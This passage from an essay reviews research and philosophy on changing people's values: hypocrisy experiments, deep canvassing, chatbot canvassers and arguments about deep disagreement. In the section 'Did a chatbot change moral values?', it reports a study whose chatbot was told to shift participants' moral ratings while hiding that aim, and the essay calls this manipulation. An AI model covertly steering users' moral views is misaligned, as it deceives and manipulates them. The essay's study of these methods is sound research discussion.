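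This is a remarkable effect for a session of less than an hour. But students could rank freedom first and equality eleventh without contradicting themselves, although Rokeach thought otherwise. They could want freedom for everyone and think equality of income much less important. The rankings alone did not support Rokeach's interpretation that the students were selfish. Students who said after the session that they were dissatisfied with themselves changed the most, and they may have disliked looking selfish, or looking like opponents of civil rights, more than being inconsistent.

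Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube later tested the method on television. In February 1979, stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington state broadcast their half-hour programme *The Great American Values Test*, which a nearby city did not receive. The presenters told viewers how Americans ranked equality, freedom and a world of beauty, and challenged them to think about their own priorities. People who watched without interruption later ranked equality and a world of beauty higher. When organisations working for related causes wrote to residents two or three months later, these viewers gave several times as much money as people who had not watched. Although the researchers could choose which city received the programme, they could not choose who watched it without interruption, and those viewers may have been more generous to begin with.

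The method has also worked on a private goal. In 1988, Shalom Schwartz and Noga Inbar-Saban told overweight adults that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness, while people who fail do the reverse. Participants who heard this lost more weight over two months than those in a discussion group or an untreated group, and they kept the advantage for another year. They had learned that their priorities differed from those of people they wanted to resemble, though their own values did not conflict with each other. A similar comparison may also have influenced Rokeach's students.

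A 1994 review by Grube, Daniel Mayton and Ball-Rokeach concluded that value self-confrontation was generally effective. But two of the three reviewers had helped develop the television test, and all the studies were done before researchers began preregistering their plans. Large modern replications would be valuable, because hardly any other brief intervention has seemed to change people's values for so long.

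### Pointing out hypocrisy

Hypocrisy is a conflict between a person's principles and their conduct. In the usual experiment, people publicly argue for a practice they already believe in, then recall times they failed to follow it. Nobody has to persuade them of the principle, and they supply the evidence that they broke it. Psychologists expect the conflict to cause cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable feeling that people try to relieve by changing something. The procedure also makes people feel guilty, so it pressures them as well as giving them something to think about.

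In a 1992 study, Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues approached women on their way to the showers at a campus swimming pool. Some signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and also answered questions about their own wasteful habits. They then showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with about 300 for women who had done neither. Women who had done only one of the two averaged about 250 seconds, but the experiment was too small to show that doing both worked better than doing one.

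Jeff Stone and colleagues (1994) used the same procedure to promote condom use. Eighty-three percent of the students who had both recorded a talk about safe sex and recalled their own lapses bought condoms at the end of the session, compared with between a third and a half of students in the three comparison groups. In both studies, participants' behaviour changed within minutes, and their principles stayed the same, as the researchers intended.

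But people can also resolve hypocrisy by lowering their standards. In a 1998 experiment, Carrie Fried had some participants recall their recycling lapses anonymously and others in a way that publicly identified them. Those who were identified became less favourable to recycling, while those who stayed anonymous were more willing to support it. Exposing someone's hypocrisy in front of an audience may therefore weaken their support for the principle the persuader is relying on.

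A 2019 meta-analysis led by Daniel Priolo found that inducing hypocrisy increases both people's intentions and their behaviour on average, though many of the experiments were small. Whether dissonance is the cause is less certain. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a classic dissonance experiment in which people write an essay against their own views. According to the theory, writers who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more than those who don't, but among almost 4,900 participants they did not.

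One hypocrisy intervention comes close to the reasoning that Campbell and Kumar describe. Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Ana Urbiola (2020) asked people in Spain how much they were to blame for violence by individual members of their own group, and then how much ordinary Muslims were to blame for attacks by Muslim extremists. Most people think it absurd to blame themselves for a stranger's crime, and participants could compare this judgment with their judgment of Muslims. They blamed Muslims less than a control group did and were less hostile to them, and the difference was still there a year later.

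These participants could have become consistent by accepting blame for the crimes of their own extremists. Few people are willing to do that, so it was easier to give up the judgment about Muslims.

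## Experience, stories and redefinition as ways of changing values

Pointing out a conflict usually doesn't change a person's principles, but some persuaders want to change what the listener cares about. For example, an animal campaigner talking to someone indifferent to pigs may find no value to appeal to and no conflict to point out, and so has to try to make them care.

### What would count as changing a value

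Suppose B hears a mother describe her son's asthma attacks and afterwards supports the congestion charge. B's values have changed only if B now gives clean air, or other people's children, more weight than before and continues to do so. B may instead have learned that exhaust fumes can bring on an attack, and so applied an existing concern for children to a new case. Or the story may have made B think more about clean air, but only for an afternoon. B may also support the charge for another reason, such as not wanting to seem heartless.

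In the expectancy-value model, new information changes b and a change of value changes v. But a rise in v alone doesn't show that a value has changed, because salience also raises v for a while. Since a value is a lasting standard, the new weight should still be there months later and should affect B's judgment of things the mother never mentioned, such as wood-burning stoves. However, if B values clean air only instrumentally, for the sake of health, learning that dirty air is more harmful than B thought will raise the weight B gives to clean air without changing what B ultimately cares about.

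To show that a conversation had changed a value, researchers would need to measure the value before the conversation and some months after it, using questions that don't mention the topic discussed. They would also have to ask about new cases, check whether relevant beliefs had changed, and compare the results with those of people who had talked about something else. Rokeach did much of this in his experiments on freedom and equality. Most later researchers have measured attitudes to one group or one policy, which is easier but provides weaker evidence that a value has changed.

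### Persuasive definition

Stevenson described a way to redirect people's admiration without new facts or experiences. In what he called a persuasive definition, a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of his example, Smith says that his friend Jones is not a person of culture, because Jones has had little education, makes grammatical mistakes and uses obvious literary references. Their friend Rodriguez accepts these facts, but says that culture "in the true and full sense of the term" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that Jones has plenty of both.

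If Smith accepts the definition, he will use "culture" to praise imagination rather than grammar and reading, and Stevenson expected his admiration to shift in the same way. Stevenson thought people more readily admire something once they have learned to call it by a flattering name. He called such words "prizes" that people try to give to the qualities they favour. A speaker can also keep a word's descriptive meaning and change its emotional force, which Stevenson called a quasi-definition. The philosopher Simon Blackburn attempted one in a 2004 book on lust, hoping to lift it "from the category of sin to that of virtue".

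Whether Rodriguez has changed a value depends on why Smith admired reading. If Smith took it as a sign of a lively mind, Rodriguez has only reminded him what he was looking for. If Smith admired learning for its own sake and comes to admire imagination instead, his value has changed. Or he may keep admiring learning and find another word for it: "Fine, Jones is cultured. He still isn't educated." Stevenson argued from examples, not experiments, so it is hard to say how often redefining a word changes what people admire.

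A persuasive definition also gives the listener no reason to accept it. Rodriguez is proposing a new use of the word, though "true and full sense" makes the proposal sound like a report of what the word already means. Smith can fairly ask why imagination deserves the praise more than learning does.

Redefinition is easiest with vague words. Stevenson remarked that a politician who promises "justice" commits himself to very little unless he defines it before the election. Redefinition can also be hard to tell apart from moral reframing. Someone who tells conservatives that true loyalty includes letting fellow citizens marry whom they love may be showing them what their value requires or may be redefining "loyalty", and may not know which.

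### What a film can give a viewer

As McKenna argued of the factory farming film, viewers can respond rationally to images that contain no argument. A viewer who sees a sow unable to turn around in her crate and concludes that this is wrong has responded to a real reason against confining sows this way.

Many viewers of a film about pig farms already think cruelty is wrong, so when they learn what some farms are like, they apply an old value to a new case. It is harder to explain a change in a viewer who already knew the size of the crates and had never cared. Perhaps she understood for the first time what the measurements meant for the animal, which is a kind of knowledge even if she can't put it into words. Perhaps she began to care about pigs for their own sake. Both could happen at once, and she might not be able to tell them apart.

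How rational the response is also depends on what the viewer concludes. Footage of one crate is enough to show that keeping a sow this way is cruel, but it is weak evidence about how many farms do it. If the filmmakers visited thirty farms and showed only the worst, viewers have good reason to condemn that farm but much less reason to condemn the industry.

In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's second experiment on meat ethics, students who saw a film as well as an argument cut their meat purchases further than those who didn't see the film, though the two groups' opinions were much the same. If the difference in purchases wasn't due to chance, it suggests that the film affected how far students acted on their opinions more than it affected the opinions themselves.

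### Deep canvassing

Researchers have more thoroughly tested stories told in conversation. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County in Florida passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two LGBT organisations feared a backlash and sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters at their doors. To measure the effect, Broockman and Kalla (2016) recruited 1,825 voters to a seemingly unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned about half to a conversation about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling.

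The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Each voter then described a time when others had judged them for being different, and the canvasser encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

The canvassers reached 501 people. Those who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them than those who did not, on a survey scale from 0 to 100 called a "feeling thermometer". The difference was still there three months later. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters who had the conversation also supported the ordinance more, by 0.36 points on a scale from -3 to +3, though only once the survey explained the word "transgender". An attack advertisement temporarily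 lowered support in both groups but did not remove the gap between them.

Broockman and Kalla could not tell which part of the conversation mattered, so they ran three larger experiments with 6,869 voters, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019). In the first, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. In the full version, canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They also asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion when they needed it, and listened without judging. Then they corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. Other voters heard only the corrections and arguments, and a control group had a short conversation about something else.

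The table gives the effects in standard deviations, averaged over the follow-up surveys. These averages include many people who answered the door or the phone but did not stay to talk, so the effect on those who began the conversation is larger.

| Experiment | Subject | Content | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Transgender people | Exchanged stories and arguments | 0.16 | 0.22 |
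| First | Immigrants | Exchanged stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| First | Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Second | Transgender people | Exchanged stories, stories on video and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Second | Transgender people | Stories on video and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Third | Transgender people | Exchanged stories and arguments, by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Arguments alone had no detectable effect. With stories, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent, and the overall effect lasted at least four months. By the last survey, though, the effect on prejudice was only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

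The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the shorter ones 5, so the extra time could explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in the second experiment. In that experiment, canvassers who only showed a video of other people's stories were as effective as those who also exchanged stories with the voter, so voters may not need to recall an experience of their own. The later *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separates three storytelling strategies that earlier campaigns had combined. Its evidence supports "perspective-getting", in which people hear what a member of the other group has been through.

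These conversations probably did not change anyone's values. In the immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman tried to make compassion more salient, and a voter who could remember needing compassion presumably valued it already. The surveys asked about immigrants and immigration policy, and even the question about compassion, which showed the largest effect, was part of the immigration survey. If voters had become more compassionate in general, their views of prisoners or the homeless should also have changed, but the researchers did not measure those views.

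Salience alone would not easily explain an effect that lasts four months, either. More likely, the voters kept their values but changed how they saw the people they had been talking about.

### Chatbots as canvassers

Deep canvassing takes trained people and a lot of time, so several teams have tried using chatbots instead. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 American adults talk with a language model about either immigration or smartphones. Talking about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. Costello (2025) wrote on social media that 30 to 40 percent of the original shifts had remained.

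The best predictor of attitude change in the transcripts was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the chatbot told them a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. But the researchers did not assign these sequences at random, and people already open to persuasion may have been more likely to have such conversations.

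In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights, using arguments matched to each person's answers on a moral foundations questionnaire. A control group had no conversation. The effects right after the chat ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the method of analysis. A week later, most of the adjusted estimates were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

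Some effects faded more than others. People's stated willingness to do things such as sign a petition dropped from 0.23 standard deviations above the control group to 0.04. The estimate for agreement with statements about transgender rights stayed at 0.09, but it was much less precise because more than half of the participants had dropped out by then. Crabtree and colleagues measured participants' moral foundations only before the conversation, so they could not check whether it had changed any of those values.

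An automated canvasser that chose from pre-written messages gave a similarly uncertain result. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) found, after statistical adjustment, that it reduced prejudice against transgender people. But participants dropped out at different rates across the comparison groups, and under worst-case assumptions about those dropouts, the effect could have been zero.

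These studies are hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuaded best with facts and did comparatively badly when told to imitate deep canvassing. The subject matter may partly explain the difference, because their participants discussed hundreds of political issues, and many of these, such as rail fares, don't involve attitudes toward a group of people. Stories may be better at reducing prejudice and facts at changing views on policy, but testing this would require an experiment that tried both methods on both kinds of question.

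Changing one attitude doesn't necessarily change others. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's messages moderated some people's views on an issue but had weaker and less consistent effects on their respect for political opponents as fellow participants in democracy.

### Did a chatbot change moral values?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They studied 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Participants read eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

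For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to shift the rating. If a participant had started above 5 it argued for leniency, and if they had started below 5 it argued for strictness. At exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. Its instructions told it to hide this aim, which many people would regard as a mark of manipulation. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios once more. These are the averages for the 26 of them whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions:

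| Scenarios | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

The chatbot probably did change people's verdicts, at least for the moment. But a one-sentence scenario leaves most of the facts open, and the chatbot's instructions encouraged it to fill them in. It could try to lower a rating by mentioning the manager's motives, the pressure he was under or whether anyone could undo the harm, and to raise one by bringing up foreseeable damage and everyone affected. A participant who thinks better of the manager after imagining the pressure on him may be applying the same standards they already had.

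Teng and colleagues had also picked scenarios whose ratings would be easy to shift. In a pilot study, people rated them close to the middle of the scale and were not very confident in their ratings, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9.

Many of the participants became stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot caused the changes. But we would also expect this pattern if people were reconsidering individual cases without changing any general standard. The experiment didn't test whether a changed standard carried over to new scenarios. The control scenarios come closest to such a test, and their average hardly changed, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Participants' ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved also showed no overall effect after two weeks.

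Choosing the direction from the first rating creates another problem, regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who gives the manager an 8 may be feeling unusually severe, so people who give high ratings will, on average, give lower ones next time even if nothing happens in between. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings in the direction they were likely to move anyway. The steady control average doesn't rule this out, because falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones cancel out.

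In reply, Teng and colleagues divided the control scenarios into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed detectably over the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to shift did change. This is a good answer for the immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is less convincing. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the high-rated control scenarios fell too, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. They take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two sets of scenarios, and the researchers report no test of whether the total change from first rating to last was larger than in matching controls. Their suggestion that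 the effect grew stronger with time also lacks good evidence, since the ratings two weeks later did not differ detectably from those right after the conversation.

The control chatbot also never discussed the scenarios. Thinking about a case for five minutes might move people towards the middle of the scale, whatever a chatbot argues. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which direction the chatbot argues, so that some people who start at 8 talk to one arguing for a 9.

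Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But people can find an argument convincing while knowing that someone is trying to influence them. Asking the participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### Reasons for a value one does not yet hold

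People acquire new values, but often over months or years and partly through their own efforts. Someone who doesn't care for classical music may decide to learn to love it. This is puzzling if, as the philosopher Bernard Williams held, every reason has to appeal to something the person already cares about. In the expectancy-value model, the music has a weight of zero for her, so no belief about how good a concert will be can raise her overall evaluation of it.

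The philosopher Agnes Callard, in her book *Aspiration* (2018), argues that a person can have a reason to pursue a value she doesn't yet hold. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is good about a symphony. The student may need the prospect of a good grade to get through one, but she also hopes to value the music for its own sake, and when she is bored she blames herself rather than the symphony. Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better one. The student acts on it knowing that it is incomplete, and she will fully understand it only if she comes to value the music.

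On Callard's account, the student is trying to acquire a new value rather than using music to serve one she already has, such as being a cultured person. If she ended the course able to impress people at dinner but still bored by symphonies, she would think she had failed.

A more worrying objection is that people can aspire to bad values in much the same way. A recruit who finds a cult's teachings empty may also blame himself, keep going and trust that he will understand later. His experience feels much like the student's, so his sense that there is something to learn is poor evidence that there is.

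L. A. Paul is more doubtful about choices that change a person abruptly. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that having a first child teaches people something they could not have learned any other way, and may also change what they care about most. People who try to decide by imagining how they would like being a parent therefore can't know what it would be like for them, and they don't know whether to judge it by the values they have now or by those they would acquire. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all tell you they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value.

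Some critics reply that we can rely on the experience of people like ourselves, as we do when choosing a career. Someone deciding whether to have a child might use surveys of new parents to estimate how satisfied they would be. This helps with the first problem more than the second, because knowing that you will be glad afterwards doesn't settle whether your future values should outweigh your present ones. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience rationally if they want to discover what the new life and their new preferences would be like, though not everyone wants to.

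"You'll love it once you've done it" can be true and still give a listener little basis for deciding whether to do it. A persuader does better with experiences that the listener can try and then stop. A friend can get a student to a concert by offering dinner first, and if she is bored, she has lost only an evening. An evening of babysitting would teach her much less about what it is like to be a parent.

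## Disagreements that no shared premise can settle

An argument needs premises that the listener accepts, and in a dispute about a basic principle there may not be any. Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer for cheap food, and Ben thinks animal suffering doesn't matter. Ben knows what pigs feel, and nothing else he values gives him a reason to care about it. Many philosophers have thought that Anna cannot persuade Ben by argument, and a simple dilemma seems to prove them right.

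### The premise dilemma

Eric Dayton set out the dilemma in order to attack it, in *Persuasive Argument and Disagreements of Principle* (1981). Any argument that Anna offers for her principle must do one of two things:

- It includes the principle among its premises. Ben rejects the principle, so he rejects the premise.
- It leaves the principle out. Then the conclusion doesn't follow. "Pigs feel pain" does not imply that causing the pain is wrong.

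Either way, Ben has no reason to change his mind.

The second half of the dilemma is false if taken literally. Anna's principle follows from a broader principle, that it is wrong to make any creature suffer for a small benefit, and the claim that cheap food is a small benefit. Neither of these is Anna's principle itself. The dilemma's defenders can repair it by saying instead that if Anna's premises imply her conclusion, Ben cannot consistently accept all of them and reject the conclusion.

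But Ben may have accepted all of them before Anna spoke, without putting them together, just as Smith had never connected his support for unemployment payments with his views on independence. If so, he has to give something up, which may be his indifference to pigs. Dayton remarks in a note that inferring takes time, so a person can infer something they at first thought was mistaken. So the dilemma works only against someone whose other views would not support the principle however long they thought about it.

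Dayton's main reply is that the dilemma would make disagreements about principles impossible to settle rationally in almost any field. Dayton thinks a doctrine with this consequence must be wrong. For example, suppose someone denies that past experience is any guide to the future. We might tell him that relying on experience has worked well so far, but this supports relying on it tomorrow only if past success is a guide to the future, which is what he denies.

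Dayton is right that nobody can use the dilemma against ethics alone and go on trusting science. His reply removes a supposed proof that disputes of principle are hopeless, but it doesn't show that any particular moral dispute can be settled. We have to examine each dispute to find that out, and some fields have more shared evidence than others. Two astronomers with rival theories can both watch to see whether an eclipse arrives on time, and they will usually have agreed beforehand that this would count as evidence. Anna and Ben can compare their judgments about particular cases, but these may differ as much as their principles do.

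### No argument convinces every possible mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, accepted the conclusion that Dayton thought had such serious drawbacks. In his essay "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (2008), he points out that a mind is a physical system. If one such system accepts an argument, another could reject it. So even a perfect argument would fail to convince some possible mind.

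Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that has always failed them, they reply that it has never worked before. No evidence from experience could change their minds, but they would still be wrong to predict that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

This shows that an argument can be good even if somebody remains unconvinced by it, so Ben's indifference doesn't prove that Anna is mistaken. The creatures are wrong because the sun will rise whatever they think, but moral realists and their opponents disagree about whether anything similar makes Ben wrong. Yudkowsky's argument is also about possible minds, while Anna only has to persuade a human being, who probably grew up loving somebody and disliking pain. She can't assume that Ben is impossible to persuade just because some imaginable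 creature would be.

### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare (1919–2002) hoped to avoid the dilemma by relying on logic and the listener's own wishes instead of a moral premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, his life's ambition was to find a way to answer moral questions rationally. He began with two features of the word "ought". A moral judgment is universal, so whoever makes it must judge every relevantly similar case the same way. It is also prescriptive, so whoever sincerely accepts it must want people to act on it.

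In Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned.

1. B says, "I ought to put A into prison."
2. Because the judgment is universal, B must accept that any creditor in his position ought to do the same.
3. C is in that position, so C ought to put B into prison.
4. Because the judgment is prescriptive, B must be able to say sincerely, "Let C put me into prison."
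5. B can't say this, so he has to withdraw his original judgment.

The argument works the same way if B owes nobody anything. He then has to imagine that he is the debtor and decide what he thinks, now, about how the creditor should treat him.

Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability* describes several ways B can avoid the argument's conclusion. B can put A into prison without claiming that he ought to, since the argument doesn't require anyone to make moral judgments. Or B can point to a difference between the cases, such as that A lost the money gambling. But then B must accept that gambling debtors should go to prison even if he is one of them.

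B's last option is to accept the conclusion. He may believe so strongly in punishing debtors that he is willing to go to prison himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic. The usual example, which the blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) repeats, is a Nazi so committed to the cause that he would apply its monstrous principle consistently and prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish.

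In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument could not defeat the fanatic. *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a newspaper report from 1966, reports him saying that no argument could compel a real fanatic, but that real ones were too few to worry about. He thought "fanatics of a sort", such as Nazis, racists and Stalinists, were much more common. Hare hoped that if such people properly imagined themselves in their victims' place, many would find they could not sincerely accept the same treatment.

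From 1972 he tried to refute the real fanatic too. His new argument treats an ideal as one more preference, weighted by how much people care about it. A person making a moral judgment must weigh everyone's preferences as if they were his own. The fanatic must then weigh his wish to see debtors suffer against the debtors' wish to stay out of prison, which will nearly always outweigh it. The result is a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

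According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seemed implausible that using the word "ought" could commit a speaker to so much. Alasdair MacIntyre had already objected to the first step. He thought the demand to judge everyone by the same standard belongs to liberal morality, not to the logic of moral language. If MacIntyre is right, Hare's argument had a moral premise after all, which someone could reject.

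It is also doubtful that many Nazis resembled Hare's fanatic. In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) studied the diaries and letters of people who carried out the killings. They argue that these people often kept familiar moral principles but badly misdescribed what they were doing. Propagandists had told Germans that they were fighting enemies who would otherwise annihilate them. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, told the Israeli police that he had long lived by Kant's moral law. He saw his refusal to make exceptions for well-connected Jews as proof that he had done his duty.

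Eichmann's case is disputed, since the historian David Cesarani puts more weight on his ideological commitments. But if Pauer-Studer and Velleman are right about the other Nazi perpetrators, philosophy's standard example of a clash of principles involves people who were partly wrong about facts. They would still have been hard to persuade, because their society had taught them to see victims as attackers. Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that abstract moral reasoning alone could not have corrected this.

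### Reasons a person cannot reach

We can also ask whether a consistent fanatic, or Ben, has any reason to change. Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from motives they already have.

Williams understood both motives and deliberation broadly. Motives include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. Deliberation includes correcting false beliefs and imagining vividly what an outcome would be like. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none. By the same standard, people can have reasons they don't know about.

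Williams held, however, that a person has no reason to do something if no sound deliberation would lead them to do it. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, even after careful thought, then his family's claim that he has a reason to enlist is false. Williams would likewise say that Anna can truthfully call Ben callous, but can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to care about pigs.

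Williams's main argument was that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. If a consideration could not move Owen even when he was thinking clearly, it could never be his reason for acting.

Moral realists reply that people can fail to see reasons they have. Derek Parfit imagined a man who will lose many years of happy life unless he takes a medicine. The man knows this and has thought about it carefully, but he has no desire to take the medicine. Parfit thought the man obviously has a reason to take it. A defender of Williams can answer that almost everybody has some motive for staying alive, so we are probably assuming the man has one too, despite what the story says.

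Christine Korsgaard noticed that which reasons a person has, under Williams's definition, depends on what counts as sound deliberation. If reasoning alone could lead anyone who did it properly to care about others, then everyone would have a reason to care about others. John McDowell suggested that a person might come to see a reason through something other than deliberation, such as a good upbringing or a conversion.

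Realists and followers of Williams can agree that no argument from Ben's present motives will work, but they disagree about whether he is missing something. This disagreement makes less practical difference than one might expect. A realist would want to take Ben to a farm so that he could see a reason that was there all along. Williams could recommend the same trip, because he allowed that imagining something vividly can show people what their own motives support.

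### Deep disagreements

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that some disputes lack the conditions that make arguing possible. He starts with a couple planning a shopping trip. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about this because they agree about so much else. They know the same roads, and both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. In a normal argument, people also agree on how to settle the question. If two baseball fans disagree about how many triples a player hit, they look it up in the record book.

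Fogelin took this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes written shortly before Wittgenstein's death in 1951. Wittgenstein compared the things we never question to hinges, which must stay in place for our questions and doubts to turn. He imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons for trusting physics, but these would soon run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". By persuasion he meant something other than giving reasons, as when missionaries convert people to a new faith.

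In Fogelin's account, a deep disagreement comes from a clash between background commitments. A dispute can be heated, or endless because someone is stubborn, without being deep. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful. For example, two people may agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat and when it could survive outside the womb. They may even agree that human life is sacred, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person.

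Fogelin's longest example is about racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because some people who benefit never suffered from discrimination, while some who are disadvantaged never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another, so the claim to compensation belongs to the group. The two sides can accept the same history and statistics and still disagree, because opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups have them too. Fogelin could not see how anyone might decide between these assumptions, and he concluded that some important disagreements cannot be resolved rationally.

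Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that people on both sides of these debates obviously do argue, sometimes at a very high level. He also thought Fogelin had the order wrong, because people often reach shared beliefs by arguing, after each side has found weaknesses in its own view and strengths in the other. He thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that people would eventually resolve the dispute about quotas, and believed they were already moving towards a position both sides could live with.

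Later events have weakened that example. In 2023 a divided US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and Americans still disagree about whether the ruling was right. A position that both sides can live with is also a compromise, which people can accept without changing their minds. But Lugg is right about the more general point that two people who can't settle a question from the premises they share today may share more premises in ten years, and neither can know in advance that they won't.

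Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), argued that deep disagreements have rational resolutions because both sides can suspend judgment. If you and I disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally trustworthy encyclopedias give different answers, we should both suspend judgment. This resolves our disagreement, although we still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same reasoning applies to the claim that groups have moral standing. Our evidence supports the claim, counts against it or does neither, and if it does neither, we should both suspend judgment.

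Feldman's reply is a good answer if deep disagreements are about propositions and both sides can assess the evidence for them. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, observes that Fogelin can also be read as saying that argument fails because the two people lack common ground. Feldman's reply does not address that reading. It also does little for people who want different things. Fogelin says in a note that deep disagreements can come from differences in preferences as well as beliefs, and a person can't stop wanting something by noticing that the evidence is balanced. A university also can't suspend judgment about whether to use quotas next year. Feldman grants that people and governments have to act, but the two sides may still want different decisions.

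In *Deep disagreements*, Finocchiaro argues that such disputes are easier to resolve than people suppose, but only by special methods. One is the *ad hominem* argument in its older sense, which reasons from the opponent's own commitments and so works only if one of them supports the conclusion.

### How often do final values clash?

Philosophers choose examples that make a clash of values as sharp as possible, and real clashes may be less sharp. In "Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental" (2018), the American blogger Scott Alexander argued that people are less principled, and easier to persuade, than they sound. For example, some people say that a country has responsibilities only to its own citizens, but then support sending aid abroad after an earthquake. Alexander concluded that most people differ in degree, such as in how much they care about foreigners, and that many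 of their values are provisional attitudes that have hardened over time.

In the expectancy-value model, such a person gives foreigners a low weight, but not a weight of zero. Any weight above zero gives a persuader something to argue from. If the disaster is bad enough and the aid is cheap enough, even a small concern can lead the person to support sending it.

A later blog post, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All*, sympathises with this but thinks that most apparent clashes of value are disputes about facts. Its main evidence is two polls of Republicans on bombing Iran, taken shortly before Donald Trump did so. Only 23 percent were in favour in one poll, while only 27 percent were opposed in the other, which had asked people to suppose something about Iran's nuclear programme. The post infers that most Republicans disagreed about whether Iran was trying to build a bomb, rather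 than whether America should stay out of other countries' affairs.

The comparison is suggestive but rough. People who are unsure count as neither in favour nor opposed, so the two figures exaggerate the difference between the polls. Two polls by different companies may also differ in more than one way. If people would support bombing a country that was building a bomb, their attitude depends on a fact, but that doesn't show that they share their opponents' values. Someone else might accept the same fact and still oppose the bombing.

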